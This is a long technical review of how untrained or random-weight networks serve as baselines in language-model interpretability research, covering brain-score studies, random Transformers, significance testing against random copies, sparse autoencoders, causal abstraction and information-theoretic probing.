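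AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, defend the architectural explanation with a different network, one built to be untrained. They started from random token vectors, added the parts of a Transformer layer one at a time, and measured the match with brain activity at each step. The last token's vector alone scored close to zero, and attention over the preceding tokens raised the score sharply. Adding attention heads and applying the same attention layer twice also helped, but position vectors and a feed-forward network did not. They call the result SUMA and predict brain activity from the 4,096 units that best distinguish sentences from lists of non-words.

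The table shows the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on the original three datasets and on two others, which AlKhamissi and colleagues used only after settling SUMA's design.

| Recordings | GPT-2 XL, trained | GPT-2 XL, untrained | LLaMA-2 7B, trained | LLaMA-2 7B, untrained | SUMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Stories | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
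| Separate sentences | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Six-word sentences (new) | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Harry Potter chapter (new) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated Feghhi and colleagues' test on the passage data and found that sentence length and position explain only a small part of SUMA's score. The two results are compatible because they concern different networks. The rest of SUMA's score may not come from attention, however. A plain average of the token vectors came close to attention in their own comparison, so most of SUMA's advantage over a single token comes from pooling the words.

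The story result is hard to trust. SUMA's correlation of 0.44 is far above the 0.16 that AlKhamissi and colleagues estimated as the ceiling for those recordings, though they think their ceilings are too low. SUMA's input at each moment was the text from the last 32 scans, so consecutive inputs overlap almost completely and its vectors change slowly. If neighbouring scans were divided between the training and test sets, SUMA would benefit in the same way as Feghhi and colleagues' model without language.

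The six-word sentences are a cleaner test because neither length in words nor position in a passage can help. Each sentence stands alone, and participants read them in random order. Both trained models score 0.34, and every untrained one scores lower. The untrained scores are still above zero, perhaps because the tokeniser splits rare words into more pieces, which would let even a random network pick up how common the words are. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a tokeniser of this kind improved the match with the brain.

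SUMA also depends partly on data, even though its weights are random. Its design was selected for scoring best on three of the datasets, and its units were chosen for their response to real sentences. Wieting and Kiela's search for good echo state settings raised the same problem.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the second claim more directly in a separate experiment with SUMA. They put Transformer layers on top of the frozen network and trained those layers to predict the next word. For comparison, they trained the same layers on top of frozen random token vectors. The table gives perplexity (lower is better).

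| Input to the trainable layers | One trainable layer | Two trainable layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random token vectors | 60.3 | 20.2 |
| SUMA's final layer | 30.5 | 20.8 |
| SUMA's selected units | 22.2 | 16.5 |

Adding a random attention layer beneath a single trainable layer halves the perplexity. With two trainable layers, SUMA's final layer no longer helps, which suggests that it had mainly compensated for a missing layer. The selected units still give an advantage, so random processing combined with unit selection does make learning easier here.

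The same models also predicted how long people take to read each word, with correlations of up to 0.453, which AlKhamissi and colleagues present as a new best result. The models without SUMA reached 0.446 and 0.442, so almost all of the match with reading times comes from the trained layers.

More recent studies are less favorable to untrained models. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared nine language models with brain responses to natural speech. In the pretrained models, the order of the layers matched the order in which the brain responses occurred. Without pretraining, the models showed no such match and predicted brain activity very poorly. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that position information is key to language models' brain scores, so position is an important control for trained models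 too.

### Training only the embeddings

A probe tests what a random network does with whatever input vectors it receives. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested what such a network can do when its input vectors are trained. They froze the random layers of small GPT-style Transformers and trained only the embeddings, including the position vectors, and the output layer, a matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction. They argue that if the model learns a task this way, the frozen layers already implement it, and training only has to find a suitable way to encode the inputs and outputs.

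The experiments used four algorithmic tasks. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In retrieval, it reads a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and must recall the value that followed a given marker. The other two tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random initialisations for networks with two layers of width 1,024.

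| Task | Random layers, output layer trained | Random layers, embeddings and output layer trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrieval | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Decimal addition | 27.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

The first column of results is equivalent to a linear probe on a fully random encoder. On modular addition, that probe learned 47.9% of its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The same kind of frozen layers solved the task perfectly with trained embeddings. A low probe score on an untrained Transformer therefore doesn't show that its layers can't compute a property, because the random embeddings may simply not elicit the computation.

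Zhong and Andreas trained their embeddings through the random layers, so these embeddings could adapt to what the layers compute, unlike the pretrained embeddings in a random-layer encoder.

On modular addition, the embeddings contribute a good deal, since training arranges the numbers in a circle, on which adding amounts to rotating. But they can't solve the task alone, because each embedding depends on only one token and the output layer is linear. If the layers in between only added up a contribution from each number, no choice of embeddings could get every sum right, for the same reason that a linear probe can't learn subject–verb agreement from separate markers for the subject and the verb. The random layers must therefore make the two numbers interact.

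The parentheses task has a vocabulary of four entries. When Zhong and Andreas also froze the position vectors, the network had only about 8,000 trained numbers, but it still scored 100% on strings of up to 60 parentheses. Of the results on untrained networks covered here, Zhong and Andreas's are the strongest evidence that random layers can do more than copy or blend their input.

The architecture contributes useful structure only when the network is wide. At width 16, random layers with trained embeddings scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained network of that width scored 97.2%. Random layers are also poor at storing arbitrary facts. In a memorisation test at width 128, they stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained network.

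On simple children's stories, a random Transformer of width 512 reached a perplexity of about 14, while a fully trained one reached about 4. The random network wrote mostly grammatical but rather incoherent text. It performed about as well as a fully trained network of width 32, although it had about 10 million trained parameters compared with the smaller network's 0.7 million. Adding more random layers did not help.

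Zhong and Andreas explain both the successes and the failures with what they call subspace selection. A wide random network computes many functions, and trained embeddings restrict its activity to a few directions in which it computes the right one. This works if the task needs only a few dimensions. When Zhong and Andreas trained embeddings to make a random network imitate another small Transformer, the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 and then 32. Language needs many more dimensions than modular addition, which would explain why random layers did so much worse on language.

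These experiments show that some functions are available at initialisation, but not that their availability makes full training easier. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether a fully trained network develops its solution from what the random layers already compute or reaches it in an entirely different way. It would help to follow the same network throughout training and check whether full training comes to use the directions that embedding-only training selects.

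## How large a gap over untrained networks counts as evidence?

Most of the studies so far compared a pretrained encoder with only one or a few random copies, so part of the gap could come from the particular random weights. Zhang and Bowman's two random LSTMs scored almost identically, but random copies of the brain-recording models sometimes differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.05 would therefore be convincing for the LSTMs but could easily be luck for the brain-recording models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test to distinguish a real gap from luck.

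### The salmon and the random BERT

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found voxels, small units of volume in the scan, that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested each voxel separately and did not correct for the number of tests. A scan contains thousands of voxels, and at the 5% level, about one in twenty voxels without any signal will pass such a test.

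*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a BERT whose weights are all random. It averages the token vectors within each of 300 sentences from film reviews and finds the directions in which these averages vary most at each layer. Several of these directions correlate with whether the review is positive or negative, at p < 0.05. According to the paper, the correlations would probably not remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

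A probe on the same random BERT also scores above chance, but a correction wouldn't help here. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas a random BERT passes on information about which words a review contains, and words such as *awful* indicate its sentiment. The probe's success is real, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to something BERT had learned.

### A test against random copies

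The proposed test compares the pretrained network with many random ones. The researcher reinitialises the network *B* times, trains a new probe on each copy and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the pretrained network) / (*B* + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the pretrained network's score is drawn from the same distribution as the untrained networks' scores. If so, and if there are no ties, the pretrained network is equally likely to hold any rank among all *B* + 1 networks, so the chance that it ranks first is 1/(*B* + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the pretrained network itself. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever the pretrained network outscored every untrained copy, even if there were only a few copies.

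With 100 untrained copies, the pretrained network passes at the 5% level if at most four of them match or beat it, since 5/101 is 0.0495. If it beats all of them, p is 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest possible value.

The number of untrained copies limits how small a p-value can be, which matters when researchers test every layer. BERT-base has 13 sets of vectors to probe, counting the embeddings. If the 13 tests were independent, a network with no real advantage would have a 49% chance of passing at least one at the 5% level, which is the same multiple-testing problem as in the dead salmon study. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0038. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, so no layer can reach that threshold, however large its lead.

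| Random copies | Smallest possible p | Layers that a Bonferroni correction at 5% allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | none |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 10 |
| 259 | 0.0038 | 13 |

Testing all 13 layers therefore takes at least 259 copies, and with 259 a layer passes only if it beats them all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of copies and that 20 are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, but the figure of 20 applies only to a single test.

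The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary, because scores from layers of the same network tend to be positively correlated. A method that needs fewer random copies is to put the scores from all layers on a common scale, record each copy's highest score, and compare every pretrained layer's score with those maxima. This accounts for all 13 layers at once, so 100 copies would be enough.

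### Three probing experiments

The paper applies the test to three tasks, each with 100 random copies. It scores every probe by tenfold cross-validation, which trains the probe on nine tenths of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats until every example has been used for testing.

| Task | Model | Input to the probe | What is random in the copies | Layers that beat the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
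| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT-base | average vector of each of 1,000 sentences | all weights | none |
| Part of speech | BERT-base | token vectors from 500 sentences | all weights | middle layers only |
| Location of places | Pythia-160M | average vector of each place name | all weights above the embeddings | final layers |

On sentiment, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as pretrained BERT at each layer, so no layer is distinguishable from the random networks at the 5% level. The pretrained model's advantage clearly grows towards the later layers, which suggests a real effect that the test was too weak to confirm.

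Part-of-speech accuracy peaks in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only those layers are significantly better than the random copies. The effect is also considerably smaller when measured against random networks than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

Failing the test means only that the pretrained layer showed no clear advantage over random ones. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about part of speech, because a linear probe can already read much of that information from the token embeddings, and it survives a pass through random layers. The paper suggests that a property a linear probe cannot read from the tokens themselves would make a useful contrast.

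The result for the outer layers is still surprising. In Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiments, BERT's top layer led a random copy by at least 14 points on part of speech, which is far more than random initialisations normally differ from each other. The smaller sample should have made the gap even larger, if Zhang and Bowman's results with few labels are a guide. The smaller sample also makes each score noisier, but it is unclear whether the noise is enough to explain the difference.

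The third experiment revisits a claim that language models contain a map of the world. A probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors of their names, and is scored by R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that it explains. Pythia's embeddings alone give an R² of about 0.45, so a good deal of geographic information is available before any layer processes the name. Names from the same region often share word pieces, and pretraining may also give similar vectors to pieces that occur in similar texts.

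Random layers on top of these embeddings lower R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The pretrained layers score slightly higher than the random ones, and by the final layers their lead is about 25 times the standard deviation of the random layers' scores. The paper concludes that the model eventually learns to encode spatial information beyond what its embeddings contain.

The test shows only that the pretrained layers score higher than random ones. A pretrained layer that merely preserved the embeddings' score of 0.45 would beat the random layers by 0.07, and that gap would be highly statistically significant because the random copies vary so little. To show that the pretrained layers add geographic information, their score has to beat the embeddings' 0.45 as well as the random layers' 0.38. The same problem arose with multilingual BERT, where random layers appeared to do worse than no layers.

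### Power and effect size

A p-value from this test doesn't indicate the size of the gap. Pythia's final layers are about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, but their p-value cannot be lower than 0.0099. A layer only three standard deviations above would probably get the same value. Researchers therefore need to report the gap both in score units and relative to the variation between random copies. For example, if the random copies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a lead of half a point is five standard deviations but may be too small to matter for any claim about what the model has learned.

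The opposite problem is a large gap measured with too few copies. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small GPT-2 models and measured how well they predict brain responses to sentences. Five were trained on children's stories in English and twenty on computer code in four forms. On one set of brain scans, the English models had an average correlation of 0.122 with the recorded activity, compared with 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for three untrained models.

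| Comparison | Gap | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| English models and code models | 0.053 | below 0.001 |
| English models and untrained models | 0.057 | 0.145 |

The larger gap fails the significance test, even though all five English models beat all three untrained ones and a test based only on this ranking gives p = 0.036. Three untrained copies are too few to estimate how much they vary, and Parra had to correct for twelve tests. Untrained copies take almost no compute to create compared with trained models, so it is easy to use more of them.

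Adding more copies, even going from 100 to 1,000, doesn't reduce the noise from having few labelled examples. For example, an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Equally good networks can therefore score a few points apart, which makes a true lead of two or three points hard to detect. That may be what happened on the sentiment task, where more sentences would help.

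The test also treats the sentences as fixed, so it can only show whether the pretrained network does better than random ones on these particular examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends separately estimating the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples, for instance by repeating the analysis on resampled data. Using a single pretrained network also leaves out the uncertainty from training, because another training run might have given a different score.

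### What to randomise

A significant result rules out only the alternative explanation that the random copies represent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to make the copies and asks researchers to report which one they used.

| What the researcher changes | Explanation that a significant result rules out |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled | the probe found a pattern by chance |
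| All weights random | a random network passes on enough information about the words |
| Weights above the embeddings random | pretrained embeddings under random layers are enough |
| One block random | the rest of the pretrained network is enough |
| Earlier checkpoint | the network already scored this well earlier in training |

Shuffling the labels is the weakest of these controls for claims about learning. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses it to test whether a language model's internal state just before it answers predicts its response to a question about conflicting values. The probe has 8,192 inputs but only 100 examples, so it could fit any labels perfectly. The paper therefore scores it only on examples it was not trained on, and repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels 200 times per layer. This guards well against overfitting, but probes on untrained networks can pass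 the same test, because an untrained network's vectors still contain information about the prompt. A significant result therefore shows that the internal state contains the information, but doesn't show that the model gained it through training.

One control that the paper recommends, rotating the vectors at the layer under study with a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, cannot work for ordinary linear probes. A probe with weights *Qw* gives the rotated vector *Qx* the same score that a probe with weights *w* gives *x*, because (*Qw*)·(*Qx*) = *w*·*x*. The two sets of weights have the same length, so the usual penalty on large weights is also the same. Probes therefore do as well on every rotated copy as on the original, and p is always 1. The control is useful for claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them.

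The gap also depends on the distribution of the random weights. Li, Amini and colleagues' protein models did much better with shuffled pretrained weights than with freshly drawn ones on one task, and much worse on another. A gap that holds under several kinds of randomisation is therefore better evidence than one with a very low p-value under a single kind.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

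Sparse autoencoders, like probes, can give plausible results on untrained networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, corresponds to one concept. To check this automatically, they have a language model write a short explanation of the texts that activate a latent, then use that explanation to judge which other words activate it. The more often those judgments are right, the more interpretable the latent is considered.

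In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence scored near chance. To score well, a random network evidently needs only to give each word a consistent vector, because an autoencoder can then learn a latent that responds to a single word, and such a latent is easy to explain.

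Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, does separate trained from random models. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, so most latents still responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well find more in trained models, even though the average interpretability score doesn't show it. The gap in scores was also larger for the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer Transformers and on chess models had found clear gaps.

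The results here also depended on how the weights were randomised. Heap and colleagues tested two baselines, one with the original weights from before training and one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. On several measures, the second came closer to the trained model. They suggest that the original weights differ from the trained ones in scale, which affects how vectors grow from layer to layer.

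*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clear separation with another method, which looks for features in the individual dimensions of a model's vectors without training an autoencoder. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a feature counts as found in the paper if it scores 0.75 or more.

| Model | Random weights | Trained weights | Features found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
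| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that remain after the random layers. A random network may be less likely to score well on individual dimensions than on a learned dictionary, because only the dictionary is fitted to the network's vectors. But the paper used one random copy per model, so a p-value for any single model could not be lower than 0.5. The gaps of 0.16 to 0.19 are convincing only if other random copies would score about the same as the ones tested.

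Other baselines keep the trained language model and randomise parts of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze the dictionary at random values, froze the weights that decide when each latent is active at random values, or let the dictionary entries move only a limited distance from a random start. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a few latents had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used latents to edit the model's behaviour.

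The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because its entries can still learn a great deal. Each entry must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can reach 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma model that Korznikov and colleagues used. Their experiment on artificial data avoids this problem because the true features are known. In that experiment, three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

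### Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps

Probes and autoencoders show what information a vector contains, but not whether the network uses it. Causal abstraction tests whether the network uses it by intervening. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might implement and learns a map from the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, replaces one variable's value in the first run with its value from the second, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

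Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task. One condition is that no layer loses information about the input. Every input then has its own vector, and a complicated enough map can send each vector to a position that produces the required output, so the map can perform the computation attributed to the network. Hewitt and Liang made the same point about expressive probes.

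The proof assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments succeed even when it doesn't. In one task, the model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and must complete "Kristi gave it to" with *Juana*. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names, then picks the right one. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights.

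However, the map failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and they improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. Nonlinear maps also needed less depth as training progressed. A trained network therefore differs from a random one in how simple the map can be and how far it generalises, but not in the best accuracy any map can reach.

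*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) responds by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network's output. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a map tailored to known examples is unlikely to do so. By this standard, the failure on new names is a reason to reject the explanation for the random Pythia models.

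Restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a trained model, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an apparent variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, but removing its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them. A trained model could therefore score higher than every random copy on such a test without using the feature being tested.

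*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a comparison with random networks "a low bar" for this kind of reason. The deeper problem it raises is identifiability, or whether the evidence singles out one explanation. In its smallest example, a network copies an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two units *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Explanations that include only *A*, only *B*, or both all predict every output correctly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single one out, because the first two are equally simple.

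Intervening on *A* and *B* separately shows which explanation is correct. If a researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation with only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the explanation with only *A* in the same way, leaving the one with both. In a real network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

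## If a random encoder matches a pretrained one, what follows about learned knowledge?

A probe sometimes scores about the same on a random encoder as on a pretrained one, with a gap no larger than the variation between random copies. Pretraining may have taught the model nothing about the property, but there are several other possible explanations, and a researcher can look for evidence of each.

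### Four explanations of a match

Word identity may be enough for the task, and both encoders preserve it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) estimated how much knowing the word reduces uncertainty about its label. For English part-of-speech tags, the uncertainty falls by 93%, from 3.61 bits to 0.26. For grammatical relations, it falls by 77%. Both percentages are probably somewhat too high, because rare words look less ambiguous in a small corpus than they are. If word identity explains a match, a probe on one fixed random vector per word type should do about as well as a probe on either encoder. The pretrained encoder should also outperform the random one on unfamiliar or ambiguous words, if pretraining taught it something about them.

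Word identity can help a probe a great deal, even on tasks that seem to need sentence structure. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, cite a probe that recovered parse trees with considerable accuracy from a model pretrained on words drawn at random. The pretraining data contained no real sentences, so the probe must have relied on the words, their positions and its own labelled data.

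The probe may also have learned the task from its labels. If so, a gap between the two encoders should appear with fewer labels or a simpler probe, just as the gap between Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs widened when they used only 1% of the labels. A network trained on the labels without an encoder should also come close to both scores. When Acs and colleagues tried two linear probes and two larger ones in place of their usual probe, average accuracy on the pretrained models changed by less than 0.25 points. This suggests that probe size matters little for pretrained models, but a stronger probe should help most on random ones.

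If the architecture already provides the feature, training can add little to it. A probe on the random encoder should then outperform probes on both simple features of the input and random encoders with other architectures.

Finally, both encoders may hold the information, but in different forms. They would then reach the same accuracy with one probe but differ with another, or on a measure such as description length. For example, linear probes tagged words almost equally well from ELMo's second layer and from the untrained Proj0, but memorised random tags much more easily from Proj0.

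Several of these explanations can be true at once. If the random encoder still matches the pretrained one with few labels, with different probes and on unfamiliar words, that is good evidence that pretraining added little that such probes can detect. Even then, the pretrained model's own predictions might reveal knowledge that the probes missed.

### The same information, trained or not

Pimentel and colleagues make the idea of equal information exact. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label *Y* and the encoder's output *R*:

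*I*(*Y*; *R*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*).

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vectors, and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is what remains after using them as well as possible.

The encoder's output is a function of the sentence, *R* = *f*(*S*). By the data-processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *f*(*S*)) can't exceed *I*(*Y*; *S*), so encoding a sentence can lose information about the label but never add any. This is true even of a pretrained encoder, whose weights reflect a vast amount of text, because mutual information is defined relative to an observer who already knows exactly how labels depend on sentences and so has nothing to learn from the weights.

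If the encoder also gives every sentence a different output, an inverse function *f*⁻¹ can recover the sentence. Applying the inequality twice gives

*I*(*Y*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *f*(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *f*⁻¹(*f*(*S*))) = *I*(*Y*; *S*),

so all of these quantities are equal. An encoder that loses nothing therefore holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different tokens or sentences the same vector. They consider this mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, though this argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The result isn't specific to BERT, and it should apply equally to a BERT with random weights. It fails for encoders, trained or not, that give different sentences the same vector. BOREP, for instance, gives the same vector to two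 sentences that contain the same words in different orders, so no probe can recover word order from it.

With perfect probes, a random BERT and a pretrained one would therefore always match, whatever the pretrained one had learned. So would a fixed table that assigned an unrelated random vector to every token of every possible sentence. Each vector would still identify its sentence, so the table would hold as much information as BERT, but no practical probe could generalise from one sentence to another.

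Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing for information in this sense tells us nothing about the encoder. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and the vectors encoding it. They recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter one. They also argue that subtracting a baseline tells us about language rather than about BERT. With perfect probes, BERT's lead over a baseline given only the word *W* would be *I*(*Y*; *S* | *W*), the information about the label *Y* that the sentence *S* adds to the word.

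They estimated this lead for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained in five of the languages. FastText and the fixed random vectors each give a word the same vector in every sentence.

| Language | Without any vector | With BERT | With fastText | With fixed random vectors |
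|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.41 |

On part-of-speech tagging, multilingual BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by at most 0.27 bits. On grammatical relations, it beat fastText in all eleven, with the largest lead in English, at 0.55 bits or 12% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that multilingual BERT doesn't seem to encode much more syntax than a simple baseline, and that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task.

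The table also shows how far real probes are from perfect ones. In Finnish, Turkish and Tamil, BERT appears to hold less information than fastText, which the inequality rules out because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. The same problem appears with the random vectors, which identify words just as well as fastText does. The probes left between 0.18 and 0.94 bits more uncertainty with them than with fastText, and in every language this difference was larger than BERT's lead over fastText. The estimates therefore depend at least as much on how easily a probe can use the vectors as on how much information they contain.

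Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. They did not test an untrained BERT, but the same reasoning suggests that the gap between it and a pretrained BERT would also mostly reflect ease of extraction.

### Information that a limited probe can use

One candidate for such a definition already existed in V-information, the quantity behind conditional probing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the V-information that *R* provides about *Y* as

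*I*_V(*R* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y* | ∅) − *H*_V(*Y* | *R*),

where ∅ means that the probe receives no vector. If the set V of permitted probes includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

The earlier example of subject–verb agreement shows the difference. If the four clauses about dogs are equally common, the plural markers for subject and verb together have 1 bit of mutual information with whether a clause is grammatical. But the best linear probe gives every clause a 50% chance of being grammatical, so the markers' linear V-information is 0. Adding the product of the two markers raises the linear V-information to 1 bit.

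The main reply to the argument from mutual information is that pretraining can make information usable without adding any. Hewitt and colleagues imagine an encoder that assigns each sentence its own integer. These integers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but the vectors are obviously more useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. The gain over the untrained encoder, if measured in cross-entropy, estimates the difference in V-information between the two encoders.

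V-information still doesn't distinguish learning from random processing. Random ReLU units can also make agreement linearly readable, so an untrained encoder can provide more usable information than its input does. Only a comparison with an untrained encoder shows how much of a pretrained encoder's V-information required training.

The result of that comparison also depends on V, the family of probes allowed. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. If the two encoders match under linear probes, pretraining made the property no easier to read linearly, but it may have made it easier to read with other probes. V-information is also defined by the best probe in the family, however many labels it would take to find. Xu and colleagues prove that for sufficiently simple families, the estimation error typically shrinks with the square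 root of the number of examples. But two encoders with equal V-information may still need very different numbers of labels, and description length can detect that difference.

### Probes that lean on word identity

Acs and colleagues rejected random encoders as baselines for another reason: probes on these encoders rely mostly on word identity. Comparing random and pretrained scores could be misleading if they come from different mechanisms.

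The objection is sound against treating the baseline's score as a part of the pretrained model's score. Fully random multilingual BERT scores 67.0%, but that doesn't mean word identity accounts for 67 points of the pretrained model's score, because the probe on the pretrained model may classify many of the same words in another way. Pretraining may even have made some of the cues in the random model harder to read, in which case the 23.4-point gain understates what pretraining added.

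The baseline's main purpose is to test whether a high probing score is evidence of learned knowledge. The objection that the random encoder reaches its score by a crude method doesn't affect this, because a probe on the pretrained model could use the same method.

The random models helped Acs and colleagues distinguish the two mechanisms. Only the pretrained models' scores depended much on the surrounding words, which is evidence that the models learned to use context during pretraining.

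### From a large gain to use by the model

Conversely, a large gain over the untrained encoder shows that training changed what a probe can extract from the model, but the model may not use everything the probe can extract.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making a property useless for the training task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the data, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample in which tense did vary. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, then probed the encoders for each property.

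The table shows probe accuracy for an LSTM that averages its states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Initial word embeddings | Property varies in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
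| Object number | random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could predict a property almost as well when it was useless for the encoder's task. No word that carried the property occurred in both the probe's training and test data, so the probes could not have just memorised those words. Starting from random embeddings lowered the scores by roughly 10 to 20 points, so much of the information came from the pretrained embeddings. They conclude that encoders can encode properties incidentally, and that probe accuracy doesn't show which information a model relies on.

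The scores of 63% to 69% with random embeddings may not require training, since an untrained LSTM might score about as well just by passing on its input. The study compared trained encoders only with each other and with guessing. Ravichander and colleagues object that random encoders don't isolate the contribution of the training task. A random encoder can indeed show only whether training made tense easier to read, and something like their constant-tense data is needed to show whether the task required tense.

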